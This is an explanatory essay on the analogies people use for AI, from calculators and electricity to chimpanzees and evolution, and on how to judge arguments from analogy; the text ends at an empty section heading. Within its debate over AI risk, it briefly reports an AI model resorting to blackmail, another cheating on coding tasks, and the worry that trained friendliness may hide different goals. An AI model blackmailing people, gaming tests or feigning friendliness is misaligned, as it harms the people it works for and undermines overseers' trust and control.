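# Comparing AI to calculators, electricity, the printing press and parrots: what the skeptics' analogies show

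## Who compares AI to calculators, electricity, printing presses and parrots?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people once thought only human minds could do, such as writing an essay or recognising a face. Arguments about its future rely heavily on comparisons with older, more familiar things. People who think the fears about AI go too far, or who expect it to work its way into society as earlier inventions did, often compare it to a calculator, electricity, the printing press or a parrot. The people who made these comparisons popular were answering different questions and do not share a single position, even though the comparisons can sound like the same reassurance.

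The reassurance responds to the worry that AI may become a highly capable agent beyond human control. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, whereas a tool does what its user directs it to do. If such an agent pursued goals that people did not share, and could outwit anyone who tried to correct it, humanity might not survive. People inside the industry now voice this worry too. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that large numbers of AI agents acting together may be capable of seizing the internet within six months to a year unless companies give more time to safeguards. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement whose text Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has published, describes a real risk that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand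 or control the resulting systems". A separate worry, that criminals or hostile states will misuse AI, for instance to create and spread a disease, would remain even if AI never became more than a tool.

People who worry about controlling AI often use an analogy, such as the arrival of an alien species, but the worry can be stated without one.

### Four comparisons and the questions behind them

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compared the chatbot to calculators in January 2023, when public schools in New York City, Los Angeles and elsewhere had banned it and teachers feared a wave of cheating. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that "we adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". In June he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", and that take-home essays would probably never be quite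 the same again, according to The Japan Times (2023). He repeated the phrase at Harvard in May 2024. Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) records that he likened the uproar over ChatGPT to earlier ones over calculators and search engines, and joked about the people who had thought mathematical education would end once nobody worked out a sine by hand. On all three occasions he was responding to the worry that ChatGPT would ruin learning.

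People compare AI to electricity when discussing how much society will change and how quickly. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera. In a talk at Stanford's business school, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that electricity "transformed almost everything 100 years ago" and that he could hardly think of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years" (Lynch, 2017). "AI is the new electricity" became his slogan. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, use the same comparison to make nearly the opposite point about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they name electricity and the internet as examples of transformative technologies that still count as "normal", and they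 expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen used the printing press to answer a third question, whether to halt or slow AI. In his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he acknowledges the harm that followed Gutenberg, including the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also thinks that anyone replaying world history would "take the printing press in a heartbeat", and that nobody alive at its beginning had any real idea of what it would bring. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

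The parrot comparison differs from the other three because it concerns what a language model is and leaves open what it will do to the world. A language model is the kind of system underneath ChatGPT, which learns from an enormous collection of text which words are likely to follow which. The name "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), where "stochastic" means roughly "governed by chance". It raises the question of whether the machine understands what it writes. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, later debated that question with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* introduces the event with the words "Do chatbots really understand?"

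Of the four comparisons, only Cowen's printing press was a direct reply to people who fear for human survival. Ng also dismissed that danger at Stanford, but he didn't use the electricity comparison to do it. He said he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses AI’s impact on education in Tokyo* (2023) reports that on the day Altman called ChatGPT a calculator for words in Tokyo, he also told his audience about his hopes for global cooperation "to reduce existential risk", meaning risk that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. The Reuters story in Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023) confirms that he spoke there about coordination between governments. His calculator remark therefore shouldn't be read as a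 denial that AI could be dangerous.

Altman used the calculator to make a point about homework, but other people use it to claim what kind of thing AI is and to argue that we needn't worry about it. In *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025) recalls an education panel at which one presenter said generative AI was like a calculator, "just a tool," and could not see what the fuss was about.

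### Source, target and role

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, by picking out respects in which someone thinks they are alike. The familiar thing is the *source*, and the thing it helps people understand is the *target*. In a textbook example from *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012), an electric circuit is like a plumbing system, so plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target. When Ng compares AI to electricity, electricity is instead the source, and AI is the target.

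Some analogies are also arguments, and these have a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out in three lines:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

The third line does not follow with certainty from the first two, and how much they support it varies widely from case to case. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because the equations for the fluid and for the twisting structure have the same mathematical form. Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785. He observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think living creatures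 inhabit them. These similarities were real, but they had little to do with whether anything lives there.

Not everyone who draws a comparison is arguing from it, however. It helps to separate four roles.

The first is *illustration*, where the comparison explains a claim without supporting it. "A chatbot takes over routine writing, as a calculator takes over routine arithmetic" is an illustration when the speaker has other reasons to believe the claim about chatbots. Teachers do the same when they explain electric current by comparing it to flowing water, an example Gentner (2025) uses in *Analogy*.

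A comparison can also supply a *hypothesis* about the target, which people then test by other means. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a group of synthetic compounds against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Similarly, companies were slow to reorganise around electricity, which suggests the hypothesis that they may be slow to reorganise around AI. Surveys of companies can confirm or undermine it. A good hypothesis can also be false. Some nineteenth-century physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the matching patterns of frequencies, but quantum theory later explained that light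 in a different way.

A comparison used as *evidence* is itself a reason to believe something about the target, as in "People kept control of electricity and the printing press, so they will keep control of AI." This use needs much more support than an illustration does. Whatever explains why people kept control of the earlier inventions must also be true of AI. The engineers can justify their water-pipe comparison with the equations the two systems share, and a person who argues this way about AI needs an equivalent.

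Finally, a comparison can serve as *advice*, giving a reason to respond to the target in a certain way, as in "schools adapted to calculators, so they should adapt to chatbots". Advice usually relies on some evidence. Adapting to calculators was sensible because of particular facts about calculators and classrooms, and the recommendation carries over only if similar facts hold for chatbots.

The wording alone rarely shows which role a comparison has. "AI is like electricity" could have any of the four. One way to tell is to ask what the speaker would lose by dropping the comparison. It was an illustration if the speaker would lose only some vividness, and evidence if the conclusion would lose its support. Comparisons used as evidence deserve to be checked by asking whether the shared feature produces the inferred one, whether an equally similar source would support the opposite conclusion,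 whether the speaker has described the source correctly, and whether choosing that source already assumes the conclusion.

The ease with which a comparison comes to mind is weak evidence that it is a good one, because people tend to think of things that look similar on the surface and often miss ones that work the same way underneath. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave participants situations that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them drew on it, compared with 30% when the parallel was there but the surface differed. A parrot utters words without understanding them, and a chatbot also utters words, so it is easy to see why the parrot comes to mind. The comparison could still be right, since, as Gentner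 also points out, things that look alike often do work alike.

### Speakers with different aims

Altman's company sells ChatGPT, and at Harvard he added that anyone who steers people away from it is failing to prepare them for "the world of the future". Rodriguez Louro thinks the calculator comparison suits such companies perfectly, because nobody expects a neutral tool to submit to audits or shared governance. Altman's commercial interest doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to ask what the comparison leaves out. He isn't always reassuring about AI, either. In September 2026 the Associated Press quoted him as wanting AI development to be "slower than it otherwise could be".

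Ng believes in AI and promotes it. According to its abstract, a later talk under his slogan, MIT CSAIL's *AI is the New Electricity*, covered "how AI can transform your business". Of all these speakers, he comes closest to the usual picture of a skeptic about catastrophe, yet his slogan is a claim that AI will be enormous. He was also seriously worried about job losses, which he wanted Silicon Valley to own up to, and he told his Stanford audience that talk of evil AI was drawing attention away from them.

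Cowen expects disruption on a scale that few living people have experienced, calls AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance", and has funded some research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But he doubts that anyone can forecast the outcome, and he treats human extinction as one of many distant possibilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of skeptic. "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics," they write in their newsletter, which now shares the essay's name, AI as Normal Technology. They say their position could seem skeptical only inside what they call the Silicon Valley bubble. They place their expectations about AI and jobs towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. Their central recommendation is to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses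 and which prompt further inventions.

Bender doubts the machines and distrusts the industry. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1956 research project whose organisers needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems and attract funders, and she says it was a marketing term even then. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) recommended, among other things, weighing the environmental and financial costs before building ever larger language models. People who cite the parrot to show that there is nothing to worry about are therefore borrowing the phrase from someone who was worried, though about different things from the ones they dismiss.

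Even so, Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* recounts that the phrase quickly became popular among AI researchers and developers, particularly those who wanted to play down what ChatGPT could do. The post also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* column by Ben Zimmer, in which Bender says that people invested in the idea of human-level AI take the phrase as an insult to the machines. In 2022 Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", applying the phrase to people instead of language models. Bender reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undercut Altman's claim to be building artificial intelligence.

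## How do critics test the analogies that predict disaster?

People who expect a catastrophe from AI may compare it to an alien species, an engineered virus or a chimpanzee raised in a family home. Critics have examined these analogies in some detail. Most of them think that people overstate the danger, but their objections are about how an analogy supports a conclusion, so they apply equally to the skeptics' comparisons with calculators and the printing press.

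### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) collects ten comparisons that people have used to discuss the danger of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that building superior AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's systems, likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everybody loses. Much earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a magic broom to work and cannot stop it.

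Barnett accepts that analogies can explain a new concept, create a mental picture, or supply an example from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. The first two are forms of illustration, which he thinks makes a bad argument however well it explains. An example from a reference class can be evidence, but he considers it weak until whoever offers it has looked for every relevant case, including counterexamples, and worked out how often the feared outcome occurred.

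In practice, he argues, audiences don't keep these uses apart. Listeners come away from a speaker's picture with what feels like a model of how AI works, even if the speaker never meant to give them one. In a later discussion, he said the word "alien" makes him think of beings who share no history or concepts with us and who, thanks to Hollywood, are bent on something like extermination. Whether future AI systems will have any of these properties is an open question, and calling them alien can imply an answer without an argument.

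Barnett also objects to how people choose what to compare AI to. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra passed on a comparison she had heard on an art podcast, in which developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and its owners may try hard to steer it, but it remains fundamentally alien to them and could tear their faces off when it grows up. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. People raise both animals at home, but the retriever makes AI sound like a member of the family rather than a threat, and he suspects it would have undermined her thesis.

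His remedy is to rely much less on analogies of every kind and to argue from detailed claims about AI itself.

Commenters accepted some of Barnett's criticism of analogies but attacked his alternative, describing AI systems directly. David Manheim pointed out that Barnett couldn't do this either, since the systems in question don't exist yet. Barnett expected AI systems to enter society to fill roughly human-shaped roles, with people inspecting and selecting them, and called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim asked what made it straightforward, since trends can also grow exponentially or break. Someone who prefers the straight line without a worked-out model of how AI develops is relying on an informal sense of what the future will resemble, which Manheim called "reasoning by analogy with extra steps".

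Another commenter noticed that Barnett's sketch sounded much like a description of raising children. If the passage had opened by describing inscrutable alien minds, the same details (AI systems everywhere, befriending hundreds of millions of people) would have sounded alarming. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. That seems a fair defence of the passage, but it is a weaker answer to Manheim's point. Anyone who expects the trends to continue needs a reason, and Barnett acknowledged that his post contained no detailed model.

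Chris Leong thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. He proposed that anyone who offers an analogy should also name a plausible rival, then explain why theirs is better or where AI lies between the two. He thought the Cotra interview had come close to this, because Wiblin also described the rival picture of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that few informed optimists think of AI that way, so it was a weak rival. Their exchange suggests that the rival should be one that opponents would actually choose.

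Another objection was that Barnett judged comparisons without considering the points people were making with them. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody complains that the two differ in almost every other way. On this view, future AI is like aliens in some respects and like domesticated animals in others, and a critic should ask only whether the comparison supports the specific claim.

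### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

The case for catastrophe depends more on the comparison with human evolution than on the one with chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most prominent people warning of extinction, rely on the evolution comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, yet it produced people who want many other things and who invented contraception. AI developers use a similar process called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better. They too may therefore end up with something whose aims differ from the ones they selected for.

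A related version of the analogy is about speed. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, so an AI's abilities might also jump during training and outpace its developers' safety measures. Writers on AI risk call this the "sharp left turn".

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison about aims misdescribes what happened to humans. It treats the ancestral world as the place where evolution trained us and the modern world as the place where the trained system was put to use. But each person learns throughout life from their own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are, in Pope's terms, different "training runs". Their differences show that two systems with different experiences behave differently, whereas the analogy depends on one trained system behaving differently once its circumstances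 change.

Pope makes a separate objection to the comparison about speed. He accepts that the leap happened but argues that its cause is missing from AI development. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it and only its genes pass on. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, in which natural selection takes a single step. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

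On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture got around an enormous waste of learning. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put their computing power into one large model instead of splitting it among millions of tiny ones. Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from its accidents. Pope still thinks that AI systems which contribute to AI research could speed it up sharply, but he wants people to study that process directly.

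Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought this went too far. He argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if people may cite a past case only when its mechanism carries over directly, they would also have to discard most or all other arguments from reference classes, and he didn't see Pope or other skeptics proposing that. His objection is a problem for anyone who rejects evolution as a guide to AI but accepts electricity as one.

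In a comment on that response, Pope defended his standard with the hypothesis that trained agents simply do what their training taught them. He considers this false, but closer to the truth than most of his readers think. The hypothesis is fairly reassuring about AI. It also predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because each generation learned from different data. The gap between ancestral and modern behaviour is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis.

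Other critics thought that Pope had simplified the history himself. The commentary *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes his inference from the differences between humans and other species today. Wolves also differ from chihuahuas, but nobody explains this by supposing that ancestral chihuahuas had a hidden reserve of loyalty. A commenter on Barnett's post defended the original comparison by arguing that our genes stay fixed, as most of a model's numbers do after its main training, and that a lifetime of learning is more like the lighter adjustments developers make afterwards. This disagreement is hard to settle by describing evolution more carefully, because it is about which part of a human being corresponds to the trained model.

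Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give a reason to agree with Pope. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. It cannot change what an organism learns during its life. They think gradient descent, which adjusts every number in the network, is closer to the way a person learns. Their example is a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and who will very probably come to think so too.

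Their analogy fits gradient descent better in that respect, but it deserves the same scrutiny as the one it replaces. Children may have inborn dispositions that make them easier to bring up, and an AI may have no counterpart to these. One reader also pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous, so human-like motives wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe. The three men also have a stake in the question. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and they open it by acknowledging that critics think the company's work will destroy the world.

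### When a similarity supports a conclusion

Philosophers have worked on the same problem using less emotive examples. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse represented an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Features in both columns are known similarities, and features in only one are known differences. Open features are those that the source has and the target may or may not have. The economist John Maynard Keynes had named these groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy in 1921. An argument from analogy concludes that the target has one of the open features.

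Counting similarities doesn't show whether an argument from analogy is good. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", said of swans, works logically like "is the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so. Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Today's Mars resembles those lakes more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the older planet was probably the better place for life, because cold makes life harder.

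Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected, within the source, to the feature that the argument carries over. She also required that the target not lack any essential part of the source's workings. For example, scientists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. In her view, the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

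The causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, among them the colour of its light, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Points attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. The guess was reasonable even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. He proposed testing it, writing "Let the experiment be made."

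Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for cases like Franklin's. He requires a clear link within the source between the shared features and the inferred one. The link may be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He also requires some reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would break it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would check which assumptions the proof about rectangles uses and whether any of them fails in three dimensions, and would give little weight to the overall resemblance between rectangles and boxes.

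An analogy that passes the critics' tests may still support only a modest conclusion. Sometimes it shows that an idea is worth investigating but not how probable the idea is. Darwin thought his comparison between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals made his theory probable only "in some very slight degree", and he relied on the many facts the theory explained.

### Five tests

Barnett's and Pope's objections, together with the work of Hesse and Bartha, provide five questions to ask about any comparison with AI.

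1. *Role.* Which of the four roles does the comparison have? This comes from Barnett's separation of explaining and picturing from reasoning about a reference class, and from the reply that a critic should judge the point and not the source.
2. *Relevance.* Does the shared feature produce the inferred one in the source, and could it do the same in AI? Hesse and Bartha supply this test, and Pope applies it when he argues that the cause of humanity's leap is missing from AI training.
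3. *Selection.* Would an equally similar source point the other way? Barnett's golden retriever is the model, and Leong's proposal turns the question into a habit.
4. *Accuracy.* Has the speaker described the source correctly? Pope thinks that people who treat the modern world as evolution's "deployment" environment have not.
5. *Presupposition.* Would anyone choose this source who didn't already accept the conclusion?

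A comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows why critics need to ask what an analogy presupposes. Some people think that AI will be safer if it improves slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by imagining someone who tries to enslave unfriendly dragons, which will roast their masters once they mature, however quickly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth affects how safe people can make them. A simpler problem is that the dragons are unfriendly from the start and stay that way, whereas people who favour slow progress hope to use the extra time to find and correct unfriendliness. The comparison would seem right only to someone who had already given up that hope.

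A speaker who has independent grounds for a claim may still illustrate it with a dragon if that helps.

### The chimpanzee, tested

Cotra brought up the chimpanzee when Wiblin asked for analogies and mental pictures that people use to think about AI, so it served as an illustration. Wiblin then explained that the chimpanzee may seem to be learning that people are trustworthy, while its different kind of mind draws other conclusions and has impulses that its owners can't relate to. The comparison conveys this idea vividly, but a listener who concludes from it that AI will probably turn on its makers is using it as evidence, and then the other tests matter.

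Whether the chimpanzee analogy is relevant depends on why a chimpanzee might attack the people who raised it kindly. Presumably it inherits impulses that a kind upbringing doesn't remove, and it grows strong enough for them to be dangerous. AI systems also grow more capable, but it is less clear what corresponds to the inherited impulses, because an AI has no wild ancestors. Its dispositions come from its data and the training its developers gave it. That training could still produce dispositions nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think it already has, and their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied in November 2025 that such behaviour was rare and looked human, not alien. Their reply concerned the systems of that time and might not hold for later ones. Both sides are arguing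 about how AI systems behave, and neither argument depends on the chimpanzee analogy.

One commenter called the golden retriever a more cherry-picked analogy than the chimpanzee, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that nobody makes a practice of breeding chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it through gradient descent. The pet chimpanzee has had a careful upbringing but no breeding for life with humans, and the dog has had both. People who worry about AI think of training as an upbringing that leaves the underlying creature much as it was, while Barnett thinks of it as something closer to breeding.

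Breeding for good behaviour can reward only the behaviour that the breeder sees. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's claim to be friendly tells us little about its goals, because its developers trained it until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They are right that a mere possibility isn't a reason for suspicion. But nobody spent months training the coworker to bring cookies, so the cookies are better evidence of kindness than the model's friendly words are.

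Cotra said only that an adult chimpanzee *could* do terrible harm to the person who raised it, which is true. The illustration doesn't depend on how often this happens, but anyone who wanted to use pet chimpanzees as a reference class would need to know the rate, along with the rates for lions, dogs and every other animal that people rear.

The chimpanzee comparison fails as evidence because it is natural only to someone who already thinks an AI's friendliness is superficial. Cotra calls the animal fundamentally alien beneath its charm. Someone who expects AI to absorb human concepts from human writing, as Barnett does, would never have chosen it.

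The chimpanzee does show, however, that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee good behavior. People sometimes assume that an AI will turn out well if its developers bring it up well. A kindly raised chimpanzee that mauls its owner is a counterexample to the general rule behind that assumption, even if many retrievers raised the same way are gentle. So a carefully trained AI that seems friendly might still be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee conveys this logical possibility well.

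The comparison cannot show how likely disaster is. One commenter thought this didn't matter much, because by their count seven of the ten people on Barnett's list put the chance of doom at 50% or less and were only trying to show that it was plausible. A possibility with stakes this high may be nearly enough to argue that researchers should look into the danger, but it is not enough to support the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title that everyone dies.

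### Do metaphors change what people believe?

Barnett claims that analogies plant false pictures in people's minds, a psychological claim that he admits is hard for him to prove. The mechanism he has in mind is an ordinary feature of analogies, which Gentner describes as inviting people to project inferences from the familiar case to the new one. This also makes analogies useful for learning. It does not show whether a passing comparison to a tool or an alien has a lasting effect on anyone's view of AI.

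In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the metaphors that the public already uses for AI. Over 12 months they collected more than 12,000 responses from a nationally representative sample of Americans. Using statistical clustering and reading by hand, they identified 20 dominant metaphors. On the whole, people saw AI as warm and competent. Over the year, its perceived warmth rose by 41% and its perceived likeness to humans by 34%. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to see it in human terms.

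Together, the metaphors and these impressions of AI accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% in how willing they were to adopt it. Those figures are substantial for a survey of attitudes, but they don't show that the metaphors came first. People may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, or a tool because they already use it happily at work. The figures also cover the metaphors and impressions jointly, so they don't show how much the metaphors contribute alone. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about AI under different metaphors, then compare their opinions, ideally both right away and some weeks later.

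Lawmakers and judges may matter more than survey respondents, because the comparison they choose can end up in a rule. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review on AI metaphors, covers 55 analogies for AI and some of their policy implications. It also describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy and, more recently, AI law. These cases come closer than the survey to showing that an analogy affected a decision, but they share one of its weaknesses, because an official who has already settled on a policy can choose an analogy to suit it.

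## Is AI like a calculator?

Altman compared ChatGPT to a calculator to reassure teachers about homework, and the presenter on Rodriguez Louro's panel made the same comparison to say that generative AI was no big deal. The programmer Simon Willison used almost the same words simply to explain what the software is good for.

### Willison's calculator for words

Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, called using ChatGPT as a search engine one of the most pervasive mistakes he saw. A language model will answer any question, but it is too small to store every fact in its training text, and it sometimes invents facts that fit the sentence. Willison suggested using it to work on text that the user supplies, for example to summarize an essay or answer a question about a few paragraphs. A calculator also works on what people type into it, and people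 don't expect it to supply facts.

Willison uses the comparison as an illustration and attaches some practical advice to it. He has separate reasons for the advice, so he could drop the comparison and lose little more than a memorable phrase. He also quotes a rival comparison, the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed image that keeps the general look but loses the exact detail. That image has little in common with a calculator, but it supports the same advice, because a blurry copy is a poor source for exact facts.

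The calculator analogy has a weakness under the relevance test, because a calculator's answer depends only on the user's input and the rules of arithmetic, while a language model's answer also depends on its training. Giving the model the facts therefore makes its answer less likely to include invented details, but doesn't rule them out. Willison had found that Bing and Bard, which fed search results to a model, added made-up details to text that should have come entirely from those results.

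Willison named another flaw in the analogy, which Andy Baio had pointed out to him. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model replies a little differently each time. Willison later added an objection from Anthony Bucci, who wrote that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and predictable controls, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended. Bucci may slightly overstate how predictable a calculator's controls are. *Calculators are needlessly bad* (Thimbleby, 2000) reviewed a state-of-the-art calculator and called its design confusing and "essentially non-mathematical". Still, a newcomer can get some idea of what a calculator does from its keys, but almost none of what a chatbot does from its empty text box.

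*Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) weighs Willison's comparison against Bucci's objections. It concludes that the phrase works as a "negative heuristic", a rule of thumb about what to avoid, because it discourages people from typing search queries into a chatbot. The phrase does much less to teach them what to type instead. The paper proposes replacing it with "maps of no territory", a reference to a Borges story about a map, but that phrase seems unlikely to help anyone who hasn't read the story.

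### Reliability over twenty steps

A machine can be repeatable without being reliable, since it could give the same wrong answer every time. People expect a calculator to be both. *Do you trust your calculator too much?*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an American experiment in which researchers gave students rigged calculators. A student asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994 would type in the subtraction and get 60 instead of 52. Only about one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong. Trusting a calculator without checking is normally sensible, but the same habit is risky with a chatbot.

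The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose an AI system has to process a company's invoices in twenty steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of complete success is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fail a twenty-step task nearly one time in five. Over a hundred steps, its chance of success falls to about 37%. To complete the twenty-step task 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps. A calculator adding up twenty invoices doesn't accumulate errors this way, though the chance that its user presses a wrong key does grow with each invoice.

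Success rates on real tasks are often higher than this. If the system or a supervisor catches and fixes half the errors, the success rate rises to about 90%. Clustered errors also ruin fewer attempts, because several fall in the same one.

The gap in reliability is also a matter of degree, since at 99.9% per step the twenty-step task would succeed about 98% of the time. So the arithmetic is a good reason not to trust today's chatbots the way people trust calculators, but it gives little reason to think that AI will never manage long tasks. Closing the gap wouldn't reassure people who worry about losing control of AI, because a system as reliable as a calculator could work for much longer without anyone checking it, which is what worries them.

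### Did schools panic and then adapt?

Altman compares chatbots to calculators to argue that people should adapt to them instead of banning them. He told the Harvard Gazette that the reaction to calculators had been overblown. He was more careful in January 2023, when Gizmodo quoted him calling generative text "a more extreme version of that, no doubt", with more extreme benefits as well. His advice depends on whether he has the history of calculators right.

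He is partly right, since some parents and teachers did fear that children would never learn to add or divide. But as early as April 1980, an American association of mathematics teachers recommended that schools "take full advantage" of calculators at every grade level, as *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986) recounts. By 1987, the best estimates were that 20% to 50% of American elementary classes used them to some extent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. By contrast, large school districts banned ChatGPT within about two months of its release.

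Schools adapted to calculators selectively. A publication of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics notes that many high schools now require graphing calculators, while simple calculators caused more controversy in elementary schools. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up?* quotes a national panel that warned in 2008 that calculators would harm children's arithmetic to the extent that they kept children from becoming fluent. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, recommends in *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that teachers still make sure pupils can recall number facts quickly. A school that keeps chatbots out of some lessons for younger children is therefore also following the calculator precedent.

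Researchers have directly studied whether the early fears were overblown. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 reports on calculators from kindergarten through high school. When students used calculators alongside traditional teaching, the average student's pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to damage them. A 1986 review by Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, found no harm to calculating skills, whether or not students had calculators during the test.

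*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 later studies. The most useful results for a comparison with AI come from tests that students took without calculators. Lower-ability students in all grades and average high school students did better on pencil-and-paper skills if they had used calculators in class. Average younger students and high-ability students were neither better nor worse at basic operations, and problem solving improved in every grade. Ellington found too little data to say whether students kept these skills over time or could transfer them to new kinds of problem.

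Altman's account of calculators holds up fairly well, except for nine-year-olds. Whether it carries over to chatbots depends on why calculators did so little harm. One reason is presumably that students in these studies still received ordinary teaching. Another is that a calculator does only the arithmetic. Bryan Alexander points out in *Two figures for generative AI* that life mostly presents us with story problems, which we have to translate into an operation before we can use a calculator. A student can paste the whole story problem into ChatGPT without translating it first.

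### Tests after the AI is gone

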